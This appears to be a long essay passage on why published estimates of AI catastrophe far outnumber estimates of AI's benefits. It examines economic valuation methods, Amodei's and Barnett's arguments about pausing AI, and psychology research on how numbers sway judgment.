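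Harms short of extinction are the best test of whether benefits are hard to count because they are diffuse, since these harms are just as diffuse. Deepfakes might cost one person her savings and change how a million others vote, and some of those people would have believed a false story anyway. If the explanation is right, researchers should have trouble totaling these harms too. They mostly do, since respondents to the survey of AI researchers rated only how much concern such harms deserve.

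But the study of 272 experts got probabilities for 24 kinds of risk, many of them diffuse, by setting a threshold for how much damage counts as catastrophic. Organizers could set a threshold for benefits in the same way. "What is the chance that the cancer death rate in 2050 is less than half of today's?" has as clear a boundary as extinction, and researchers could check the answer in 2050. Asking the question for a world with advanced AI and again for a world without it would supply a baseline. Economists could then help estimate the value of the benefit. Murphy and Topel, for example, estimated that cutting American cancer deaths by just 1% would be worth about $500 billion.

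### How economists value research and vaccines

The benefits of scientific research are about as diffuse as benefits get. A discovery helps the firms that copy it and the scientists who build on it decades later, but hurts the firms whose products it replaces. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing any of these effects separately. (This is the economist Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who modeled extinction.)

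In "A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation", Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers imagine that the United States stops all innovation for one year, then resumes the same projects. Every later advance arrives a year late. Since innovation raises income per person by about 1.8% a year, people in every future year are 1.8% poorer than they would have been. With a discount rate of 5%, the loss is worth 1.8/5, or 36% of one year's output. The country saves a year of research and development (R&D) spending, which is about 2.7% of output. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives 13.3, so a dollar of R&D brings $13.30 in benefits on average.

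Like the example of the early cure, this method counts the delay and not everything that later generations do with the discoveries. It also avoids most double counting. When one firm takes customers from another, the gain and the loss cancel out in GDP, and total R&D spending includes failed projects. However, the method can't show which research produced the benefits.

The estimated return depends on what is counted and how soon the benefits arrive. New ideas often help only after firms have bought machines that use them, and including the cost of those machines lowers the return from $13.30 to between $4 and $5.30. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the return instead falls to $4.90. Counting longer lives and better products that GDP misses would raise it. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative figure and think that $10 or even $20 is possible. Coefficient Giving's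 *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, in which a large funder explains its grants, cites about $14, which is close to the simple calculation and well above the conservative figure, but warns of "enormous uncertainty".

The same formula could produce a benefit estimate for AI. If AI brought all innovation forward by one year, the gain would also be 36% of a year's output, or about $11 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. An expert panel could estimate how many years AI will save, and the formula would convert that estimate into dollars. The panel's guesses might be poor, but they would be at least as well founded as guesses about extinction.

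The benefits of vaccines take more detailed work to estimate, because vaccines protect people from particular diseases at particular ages. Shattock and colleagues combined 22 models of 14 diseases in 194 countries and compared the past 50 years with an imagined history in which nobody received those vaccines after 1974. Their models include the protection vaccinated people give to people around them. They estimate that vaccines prevented 154 million deaths, nearly 94 million of them from measles.

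They also accounted for double counting, where the same child could be counted as saved from both measles and whooping cough, and found that it changes the total by only about 0.01%. They left out the wider economic gains because those are harder to attribute. Their weak point is uncertainty, which they couldn't fully carry through so many models, and they warn against treating their computed ranges as limits on the final figures. For a smaller set of diseases and countries, *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* puts the deaths averted between 2000 and 2030 at 69 million, with a 95% credible interval of 52 to 88 million.

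The 154 million is like the 50 million in the example of the cure, not the five million, because its baseline is a world with no vaccination at all. That baseline overstates what the World Health Organization achieved by launching its vaccination program in 1974, since some countries would have vaccinated their children anyway, perhaps a few years later.

Both studies are about the past, whereas Clancy estimates future effects, as anyone assessing AI has to. He combines the historical benefits of science with forecasts of the harm that new biotechnology might do. By his preferred estimate, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If there is no risk of ending civilization, the new dangers from science would have to raise annual mortality by more than about 0.15 percentage points to outweigh its benefits, and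 the forecasts are well below that.

Including the end of civilization makes the answer less clear. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, anyone who trusts the experts should oppose faster science if the future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare, while someone who trusts the superforecasters should oppose it only if they value the future enormously. A benefit estimate should help to answer how good the future could be.

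### When the benefits are astronomically large

Some people think measuring the benefits precisely is pointless, because a good future would be so valuable that only the chance of reaching it matters. Bostrom made the classic case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He agreed that delaying technology loses a huge number of possible future lives, but a civilization that spread through space could last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades would lose only a tiny fraction of that time. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, he concluded that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 paper gives delay much more weight because it counts only people already alive.

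An online calculation in favor of pausing AI applies similar reasoning in dollars. It gives superintelligence a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if it waits until 2100. It values a good outcome at $10^26, about the yearly output of a trillion Earths. A bad outcome costs $10^18, too little to affect the result. Waiting costs $10^24 in preventable death and suffering, or 1% of the value of the good outcome. The expected value is then about $5 × 10^25 for building it early and about $7 × 10^25 for waiting.

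If the good outcome were worth $10^30 and waiting still reduced its value by 1%, the decision would be the same. Pausing is better as long as it raises the chance of success from 50% to just over 50.5%. Precision about the benefits is pointless here, because the argument only requires that waiting reduces the total value by a tiny share and makes success more likely.

The argument for a pause stops working when either condition fails. If other dangers, such as engineered viruses, had a 0.5% chance each year of ending civilization, and an early, successful superintelligence would have removed them, 66 years of waiting would cancel the pause's advantage. Discounting the future by 0.5% a year would do the same. A pause might also become permanent, and with these figures a 28% chance of that is enough to make building early the better choice. If waiting made success less likely, perhaps because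 less careful developers took over, the $10^26 would count just as heavily against the pause.

People who care mainly about those now alive can't treat 66 years as negligible either, since most of today's adults would be dead by then. The $10^26 figure also depends on a trillion Earths being a trillion times as good as one. If well-being has an upper limit, as in some versions of Charles Jones's model, a good future may be worth only a few times what people would lose by waiting, and the size of the benefit matters again.

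Most decisions about AI are much smaller than whether to build superintelligence this century. A health ministry choosing between an AI screening program and more nurses needs to know how many lives each would save, and the number of galaxies humanity might settle has no bearing on that choice. The argument from astronomical stakes can therefore explain why some longtermists don't bother to measure AI's benefits, but not why surveys of ordinary AI researchers, most of whom may not share its assumptions, leave those benefits out.

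### How much of the gap difficulty explains

Estimates of benefits and catastrophe should be compared at the same level of care. A careful benefit estimate, with a baseline and a distribution, is obviously harder to produce than a quick answer about extinction. A careful catastrophe estimate also needs a baseline and has to deal with attribution, and hardly anyone has produced one. A quick benefit estimate would take one more question in a survey.

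The difficulty of counting is therefore a good explanation for why nobody has a trustworthy total for the benefits of transformative AI, and why economists concentrate on office work and chatbots, for which they have data. It explains much less of the gap in rough estimates, which make up most of the published numbers about catastrophe. Extinction risk is still easier to state in an interview, because it is a percentage and needs no unit. That may make catastrophe estimates somewhat more common, but it hardly explains why there is no median forecast of the healthy years AI will add to people's lives.

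## Why authors put numbers on one side and write essays about the other

If rough benefit estimates would be easy to collect, perhaps the people who write about transformative AI don't want them, or think their time is better spent on risk. Outsiders can rarely confirm such motives, but the head of one leading AI company has explained his.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opened *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 by explaining why he and the company had said so little about AI's benefits. His main reason is that market forces will produce the technology and many of its benefits whatever he says, while people's actions can greatly change the risks. He also worries that an AI company that praises AI can come across as a propagandist, or as trying to distract people from the downsides. He dislikes it when public figures talk about the future like prophets leading their people to salvation. He adds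 that the few people who discuss radical AI futures often do so in a science-fiction tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, which makes others take them less seriously.

Worries about propaganda, grandiosity and science fiction are reasons to avoid enthusiasm, but not to avoid numbers. A table of expected cancer deaths with and without AI wouldn't sound like a prophecy. Readers might distrust such a table from a company that sells AI, but the company could pay outsiders to make it and let them publish whatever they found. Only the leverage argument could justify not estimating the benefits.

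Amodei also predicted that he would keep talking mostly about risks. In January 2026 he published a sequel, "The Adolescence of Technology" (Kahn, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, 2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worries that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong. In 2024 he had written that most people underestimate the benefits too. Someone can therefore write mainly about catastrophe and still expect enormous benefits.

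### How the essay estimates AI's benefits

Amodei starts by assuming that "powerful AI" exists, meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks how much it would help. Extra intelligence is of little use when something else is holding up the work, just as hiring another pilot does little for an air force that has run out of planes. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so some experiments can't be rushed. Data may be missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and physics also set limits.

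For biology, he estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR or mRNA vaccines, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries ten times as fast. In 5 to 10 years, it would then make 50 to 100 of them, which would take human biologists 50 to 100 years.

He has some evidence that intelligence is the bottleneck. The same few researchers often make several of the big discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them at the same time. He doubts that AI could speed up discovery a hundredfold, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

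This makes faster discovery plausible, but the tenfold figure is still a guess, because the same facts would fit a threefold or thirtyfold increase. Patients must also wait for clinical trials, which Amodei thinks are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months.

The essay contains several figures for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives.

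| What might happen | Amodei's basis for it | Could events prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more | Death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades | Yes, through health statistics |
| Human lifespan doubles to 150 years | Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century | Not within ten years, since nobody would yet have lived that long |
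| About half of the health benefits reach the poorest countries | Past campaigns eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio | Only if someone first defines how to measure the benefits |
| Developing economies grow by 20% a year | Some East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year | Yes, but he calls it a "dream scenario" |

Some of these figures don't follow from the trends they are based on. If cancer death rates keep falling by 2% a year, they will be 64% lower in 50 years and 87% lower in 100. A 95% reduction would take almost 150 years, so compressing a century of the current trend into a decade wouldn't be enough. Life expectancy rose by 35 years in the 20th century, and another 35 would bring it to 110. Amodei gets 150 by assuming that it doubles again, though he acknowledges that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths and that slowing aging is a different problem.

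He also writes that growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. He puts African income at about $2,000 per person, and China's is around $13,000. At 20% a year, an economy grows to 2.5 times its size in five years and 6.2 times in ten. Africa would therefore need the full ten years, and longer if its population keeps growing. These are mistakes of degree, and readers can find them only because he gave figures instead of just describing a healthier, richer world.

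The essay doesn't give a probability that any of this will happen. Amodei describes a world in which "everything goes right", and says his health predictions are "not based on any rigorous methodology". He doesn't estimate the value of longer lives or of the cures he expects for most mental illness. He gives no figures for peace and democracy because he sees no strong reason to think that AI favors them. He is also unsure how people would earn a living once AI can do nearly everything more cheaply.

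The essay would be much more useful if it estimated the probability that lifespans will double. Suppose everyone alive today would gain 75 years if lifespans doubled and lose 40 if humanity died out. At a 10% risk of extinction, each person's expected loss is four years. A chance of doubled lifespans above 4/75, or about 5%, would make up for that. This counts only people alive today and assumes that neither outcome would occur without AI. But asking a panel of biologists whether the chance is above 5% is no harder than asking computer scientists about the risk of extinction.

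Amodei seems to agree that experts should do this work. He wrote that it would be valuable to bring together specialists in biology, economics, international relations and other fields to write "a much better and more informed version" of his essay, which he offered as a starting point.

As of October 2026, no such group appears to have done so. The closest candidate is the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection of 21 essays (described in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In one, Gabriel Unger, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, discusses AI's economic possibilities for a country whose productivity has stagnated for most of the past 50 years. The essays bring in the expertise that Amodei wanted, but they are separate pieces rather than a joint forecast. The expert panel's planned round on AI's benefits, which the Forecasting Research Institute announced in 2026, might come closer.

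### Other optimists

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is more enthusiastic than Amodei and gives fewer figures. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he promises a patient AI tutor for every child, faster science and fewer deaths in war, without estimating the size of any of these benefits. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Someone who makes that accusation should have some idea of how many deaths there would be, but he gives no estimate.

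Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has sometimes been more specific. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) he proposed taxing large companies and land, and calculated that the tax could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. Anyone can check his arithmetic, but he was calculating what the tax would raise if companies and land rose greatly in value. He didn't compare that with a world without AI, so the figure doesn't measure AI's benefits. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he predicted that AI systems would probably produce novel insights in 2026 and that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. Those predictions can be tested, but they don't measure how much better off people would be.

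Altman, like Amodei, is more willing to say when AI will be able to do something than what it would be worth. The surveys of AI researchers have the same bias.

### The case for studying risk first

Amodei's leverage argument rests on the idea that research is useful to a decision-maker only if it could change the decision. A company about to sell an AI for designing drugs would go ahead whether economists expected it to save one million lives or two. But a test showing that the AI also helps people design viruses might stop the sale or lead the company to add safeguards. A researcher would therefore do more good by running the test than by estimating the lives saved.

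Irreversibility strengthens the case for estimating catastrophe first. If a cure comes five years late, later patients still get it, but nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. Since few people work on these questions, it seems reasonable for them to start with the outcome that can't be undone.

But market forces lead companies to pursue the benefits that someone will pay for. Companies have good reason to develop a drug for rich patients with heart disease and much less to deliver a malaria vaccine to villages that can't afford it. Amodei says that fast growth in poor countries is "not what happens by default", and that spreading AI's health benefits would take a huge effort from governments, charities and AI companies. People's actions can therefore change some of the benefits as well as the risks. By his own argument, somebody should estimate those benefits, because a foundation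 has to choose between funding vaccine delivery and safety research.

A delay is also irreversible for the patients who die during it, so "we can always do it later" isn't true for everyone. Extinction would still be worse, because their children and grandchildren would die too.

The leverage argument is weakest when applied to proposals to pause AI, because it assumes that the benefits will arrive anyway, and a pause is meant to hold back the technology that would bring them. Some proposed delays are very long. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" halt to large training runs, and Ord has argued for a "long reflection" before humanity starts irreversible projects. The philosopher William MacAskill reportedly suggested that this reflection might last a million years.

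Someone who supports a pause can't dismiss the benefits as inevitable. They need to estimate both how much the pause would reduce the risk and how much benefit people would lose by waiting.

### Counting the deaths during a pause

Matthew Barnett says in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) that waiting would do enormous harm. Barnett is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and he expects advanced AI to make medical progress much faster. In a comment on Bostrom's 2026 paper, he accused the readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, of treating this harm as taboo. He thinks they know that a pause could harm billions of living people, including their own parents, but avoid giving this serious weight because the thought is uncomfortable.

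In another online exchange, he supposed that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that pausing for ten years would halve it to 1%. About 63 million people die each year, a number that should rise to around 74 million by 2035, so he used 68 million as an average. If AI could have prevented all of these deaths, a ten-year pause would result in 680 million more deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population. The pause would lower each person's risk of dying from AI by one percentage point but raise their risk of dying from other causes by 8.3 points.

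In this calculation, a pause has to reduce the risk by about 0.83 percentage points for each year it lasts to break even. A two-year pause that cut the risk from 2% to 1% would fail, because 1.7% of the population would die in those two years. But these figures assume that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, including those from car accidents. The two-year pause would be worthwhile if AI could prevent less than 60% of deaths, and the ten-year pause if it could prevent less than 12%. Barnett's result therefore depends on an estimate of AI's medical benefits that neither he nor his opponents had.

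The calculation also counts every death equally. Most of the 680 million would be old, while extinction would kill children too. Barnett argued that this matters less than it seems, because AI medicine might have given the old many more years, but he didn't put a number on that benefit.

Barnett's opponent accepted much of his reasoning. He agreed that a pause would be bad if it reduced the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future generations counted for nothing. But he expected a larger reduction, and he did care whether humanity went extinct. He added that he was in his mid-20s and unlikely to die of natural causes soon, so a slowdown was good for him personally. Barnett replied that an American man of 25 has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, and asked whether his opponent had any older relatives he cared about.

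Others disagreed with Barnett about what a pause could achieve. One participant in a related discussion thought that a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk. If the risk starts at 10%, halving it with a five-year pause lowers it by one percentage point per year of delay, slightly more than enough to justify the pause. If it starts at 2%, the reduction is 0.2 points per year, which is not enough. So two people can agree about AI's benefits and about the proportion of the risk a pause would remove, yet reach opposite conclusions because their initial estimates of catastrophe differ.

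Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly lower it. He argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. That describes those technologies well, but it requires people to survive the failures and learn from them, and no one would survive extinction. He would accept a one-year delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point. He considers the cases in between an empirical question.

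He also points out that the usual stories about extinction require extremely capable AI, which could help people just as profoundly. A forecaster who thinks machines will be able to build microscopic weapons already has a view about technology that might cure aging. One reader replied that a cure for aging is harder to reach than extinction, because the cure is a narrow goal while an AI could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing almost any large goal. That is a fair reason to give the cure a lower probability, but not to leave it without an estimate.

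Another reader, Charlie Guthmann, doubted that medicine would speed up so much. He wrote that new drugs take at least seven years to win approval and that medicine is mostly not short of ideas. If trials and laboratories are the bottleneck, AI would prevent a smaller share of deaths, and a pause would do less harm. A long approval process alone wouldn't reduce that harm, because a pause would delay every later step too.

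Guy Raveh suggested that companies could avoid the choice by speeding up specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slowing down general-purpose language models. Barnett doubted this would work. He argued that extra spending on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed other industries to develop first, including one that could make liquid helium on a large scale. He expects general-purpose AI to bring more medical progress because it can speed up all of those industries, but he thinks the same abilities make it dangerous.

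Some objections did not depend on the size of the benefits. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader said that slowing medical progress fails to help people but doesn't harm them, just as a scientist who retires early doesn't harm the patients she might have cured. Barnett answered that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, since governments would have to stop companies by force. Their disagreement affects which side has to justify its position, but a government would want to know the number of deaths either way.

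Barnett guessed that, by common sense, an extinction risk of about 1% would justify delaying AI by a year. The participant who favored a well-timed pause gave 0.1%, and 0.002% by his own values if the only harm from waiting was the deaths of people alive now. Another thought society would refuse even a 0.1% risk to get AI a year sooner, and guessed it would accept something nearer 0.01%. These answers span a factor of 500. Some of the spread comes from how much each person cares about future generations, but nobody cited a forecast of how many lives would be saved by getting AI a year earlier.

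Barnett's charge of a taboo is too strong, because people in the safety community do discuss what would be lost in a pause. Bostrom has written about the losses from delay since 2003, and Barnett's critics answered him in detail, with numbers, on the forums he was criticizing. One critic objected that many people there dread losing their families to AI, and that the far future often enters their calculations but isn't at the center of what they feel. A milder version of the charge seems right, though, because the community relies on guesses for the size of those losses.

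### Money and motives

A more cynical explanation is that people study what they are paid to study. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI risk researchers are paid to be doomers. He invests in AI companies, so he has a larger financial interest than most of the people he accuses. Money can't fully explain the gap, because AI investors would gain from impressive benefit estimates and could easily afford to commission them.

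The evidence on funding is thin and mixed. Joseph Carlsmith produced his 5% estimate of existential catastrophe while working for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving. Matt Clancy also worked there when he weighed the benefits of science against its dangers, and by his preferred estimate the benefits were far larger. So one funder paid for careful work on both sides, though Clancy's estimate covers science in general, not transformative AI.

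Anthropic estimated AI's effect on productivity using data from the product it sells. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published even odds of explosive growth before they founded Mechanize with Barnett, so the company can't have caused the estimate, but it does give them a reason to defend it now. Nobody seems to have added up the grants for catastrophe estimates and for benefit estimates, so the claim that money favors catastrophe is a guess.

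Beliefs rooted in science fiction wouldn't explain why AI catastrophe is estimated more often than AI's benefits. Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026) describes a paper in which three economists argue that an ideology with such roots has gripped the AI community. They use it to explain why companies concentrate on replacing workers, along with the simpler reason that replacing people looks cheaper. Even if they are right about what AI researchers believe, a person who expects machines to surpass humans at everything should expect huge benefits or a huge disaster, and could give a number for either.

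Few authors' motives are documented. Amodei has explained his silence about the benefits, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up technology. Their reasons may be common among people who work on AI safety, but no survey appears to have asked authors why they estimate the risk of catastrophe and not the benefits.

Many decisions depend more on the risk of catastrophe than on AI's benefits, so researchers who want to help with those decisions are right to study catastrophe. A government choosing how much to spend on safety research, or which tests a company must run before a release, needs to know about the risk, and will get most of the benefits either way. For such decisions, the second premise of the argument about bias, that the gap reflects who writes and what is easy to count rather than what matters, is wrong.

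The premise is more convincing for decisions about whether to build transformative AI and how long to wait. The benefits matter as much as the risk in those decisions, and neither Amodei's reasons nor the difficulty of measuring the benefits justifies omitting even a rough estimate of them. Bostrom's 2003 argument would justify that omission, but only for people who give enormous weight to future generations and expect a pause to make humanity's survival more likely.

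## Whether the imbalance distorts public judgment

The third premise of the argument about bias is that people give more weight to the side that has numbers. Psychologists have tested a similar claim, but with hotels, employees and charities rather than AI.

### Numbers against words

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one, 1,000 people chose between a cheap hotel with a middling rating and an expensive one with a top rating. Half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of dollar signs. Of the people who saw numerical prices, 33% chose the expensive hotel, compared with 52% of those who saw numerical ratings.

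Another experiment ruled out the explanation that a row of stars is just vaguer than a number. It asked 2,000 people which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance in the company and the other more likely to stay. Some participants saw these chances as percentages. Others saw them as phrases, and the researchers told them exactly what each phrase meant ("almost certain" was 95%).

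| Chances shown as numbers | Share promoting the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

The difference between the top two rows could easily be due to chance, but putting numbers on only one side changed the result by 6 to 16 percentage points. If people judge AI the same way, a report that gives a percentage for extinction but describes medical benefits only in words would distort readers' judgment. Its writers could fix that by giving numbers for both or for neither.

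Chang and colleagues think people favor the quantified side mainly because numbers are easy to compare. The effect shrank when the researchers replaced scores of 75/100 and 25/100 with the equivalent but awkward 51/68 and 23/92. It was also stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers, though actual skill with numbers made no difference. Putting a number on cost didn't make people think cost mattered more. The evidence is also against the idea that numbers sway people by seeming precise and therefore credible. People favored the quantified side just as reliably when the researchers gave a range, such as $25 to $45 for a restaurant, instead of a single price. A catastrophe estimate with a wide range might therefore distort judgment as much as a single figure of 10%.

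The effect can cost people money. In one experiment, participants hired a worker for a quiz and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They saw each candidate's scores in a math game and a game about angles, and the math score better predicted quiz performance. Participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less than those who saw the math score as a number.

This is good evidence for the premise in general, but it only partly applies to AI. Most participants compared two options that each had a figure, whereas a person who reads that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity has nothing to compare it with. The experiments are more relevant to a choice between two policies, such as releasing an AI now at a 10% risk or in five years at 5%.

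Giving an estimate of catastrophe more weight doesn't always make people more afraid. A reader who sees the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% may conclude that extinction isn't worth worrying about, and Lina Khan considered herself an optimist for estimating 15%. One-sided numbers could therefore bias the public toward complacency, depending on which ones people see.

### Judging one thing at a time

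*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) tries to explain why people often prefer one option when they see two side by side but the other when they see each alone. In an example from Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favorably than a set that had those 24, 7 more intact pieces, and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets together, they favored the larger one.

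It's hard to know whether 24 pieces is a lot, but anyone can see that broken plates are bad. People judging one set alone rely on whatever is easy to evaluate, even if it isn't what matters most. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many such reversals and explained them the same way.

For AI, this suggests that quantifying the benefits might not help much. Few people know whether a 0.7% gain in total factor productivity over ten years is good news, and even an extra $11 trillion a year is difficult to picture, whereas people can see that extinction is terrible without comparing it with anything. A forecast that cancer deaths will halve would be easier to judge, which is a reason to estimate benefits in lives or healthy years as well as output.

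The size of the extinction risk is also hard to evaluate. Most readers couldn't say whether 5% is high or low for a new technology, so they may react to the word "extinction" and ignore the percentage. If so, the headline would have much the same effect without a number.

Sometimes one side of a choice can't be quantified. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* gives the example of terminal cancer treatment, where a doctor can estimate how long a patient will live more easily than how good that life will be. It reports advice from Chang and colleagues to stress how large the unquantified side is. Writers like Andreessen already do this for AI, so the lack of benefit estimates needn't give the public a poor impression of the benefits.

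### How information about risk changes perceived benefits

News about one side can also change what people think of the other. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* that people who judge an activity to be risky tend to think it has few benefits, and vice versa. That is odd, because people usually tolerate dangerous activities only if they are useful. Alhakami and Slovic linked the pattern to people's overall opinion of an activity.

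Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suspected that people use their feelings about a technology as a shortcut for judging both its risks and its benefits. They asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and air travel. About half had to answer within roughly five seconds, which left little time to weigh pros and cons. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it, where −1 would mean the ratings were perfect opposites and 0 that they were unrelated.

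In a further experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about each. Every text covered only risks or only benefits. After reading that nuclear power was fairly safe, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text didn't mention benefits.

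The individual results were less consistent than these averages. Only half of the texts had the intended effect on a student's rating of the thing they described. When they did, the student's other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the wrong way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain.

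| Text about a technology | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| Its risks are high | Benefits down 1.01 points |
| Its risks are low | Benefits up 0.74 |
| Its benefits are high | Risks down 0.62 |
| Its benefits are low | Risks down 0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held up. The fourth was that people who read that the technology's benefits were low would think it riskier. They didn't, and the original experiment had shown signs of the same failure. Hearing little about AI's benefits therefore probably doesn't make people more afraid of it, though hearing about its dangers could still make them think it less useful.

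The table seems to show that bad news affects judgment more than good news, since reading about high risks changed people's benefit ratings more than reading about high benefits changed their risk ratings. The replication by Efendic and colleagues supports this only weakly. They found no clear sign that the link between the two ratings was stronger for high risks than for high benefits, so the text about high risks may have been more persuasive. They also point out that nobody has shown that feelings cause the link. People might take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

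These texts were descriptions, which matters for the argument about AI. The one about the dangers of nuclear power mentions Chernobyl and radioactive waste but gives no probability of an accident. If warnings about extinction lower the public's opinion of AI's benefits, they might do so just as much without a p(doom).

### When a promise has the advantage

Critics can more easily attack a forecast that includes a number. Amodei's forecast for cancer deaths failed a simple check against the current trend, while Andreessen's promise of an AI tutor for every child is much harder to prove wrong because he doesn't say how much the children would learn. Critics are just as hard on catastrophe estimates, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. A vivid promise may therefore persuade the public more than a careful estimate that has been criticized in detail.

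Chang and colleagues acknowledge earlier research that supports this view, in which the story of a single victim draws more sympathy than statistics about many. Their own experiments don't show which effect is stronger, because they compared numbers with phrases like "highly likely" or a partly filled bar. No participant read a personal story, such as one about a mother whose cancer had disappeared.

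Warnings about extinction may also be less persuasive than other messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say that campaigns about existential risk haven't led to lasting public action. They attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty grasping exponential growth, and the risk's lack of connection to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health.

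Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to take part in governing AI, so they judge messages by whether people act. That standard is demanding, because someone could read a catastrophe estimate, believe it and oppose AI in every poll without ever writing to a politician.

### Experiments with headlines about AI

The best direct evidence on AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI ending humanity, about harms it causes now, or about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

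In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The third experiment found a similar increase of 0.25. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. So reading alarming news once has a small effect on what people think AI can do.

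Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from nearer problems like biased decisions and misinformation, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, which had a larger sample. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, takes this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that extinction talk could still change what institutions fund and regulate.

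People can therefore become more afraid of extinction without caring less about deepfakes, but they might still lose interest in AI's benefits, such as new medical treatments. Participants also rated AI's benefits. The published article charts those ratings for each group but doesn't estimate how much the extinction headlines changed them. The data are public, so somebody could calculate this without running a new experiment.

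Even that analysis would reveal little about the effect of numbers, because Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but didn't separately vary whether a claim was a percentage or a description. They also report no follow-up with the same people, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted. One exposure in an online survey may affect people differently from years of hearing about p(doom), because repeated warnings could add up or people could get used to them.

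### Why worried polls don't prove the case

Suppose a poll finds that 60% of the public is worried about AI and 30% is hopeful. That result wouldn't show that the many published catastrophe estimates caused the worry. People may be worried for other reasons, such as expecting to lose their jobs, having seen convincing fake videos, distrusting the companies that make AI, or having read about a system that went badly wrong. The poll also wouldn't show that people worry too much, because it doesn't measure what they would think if they had equally rigorous estimates of AI catastrophe and AI's benefits.

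The answers in the Hoes and Gilardi experiments fit these other explanations fairly well. Respondents thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than of causing current harms or benefits, and they also thought a catastrophe was less likely. They thought all three would have a similar impact if they happened. They were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. If catastrophe estimates were the main source of public worry, extinction should have ranked higher among their concerns.

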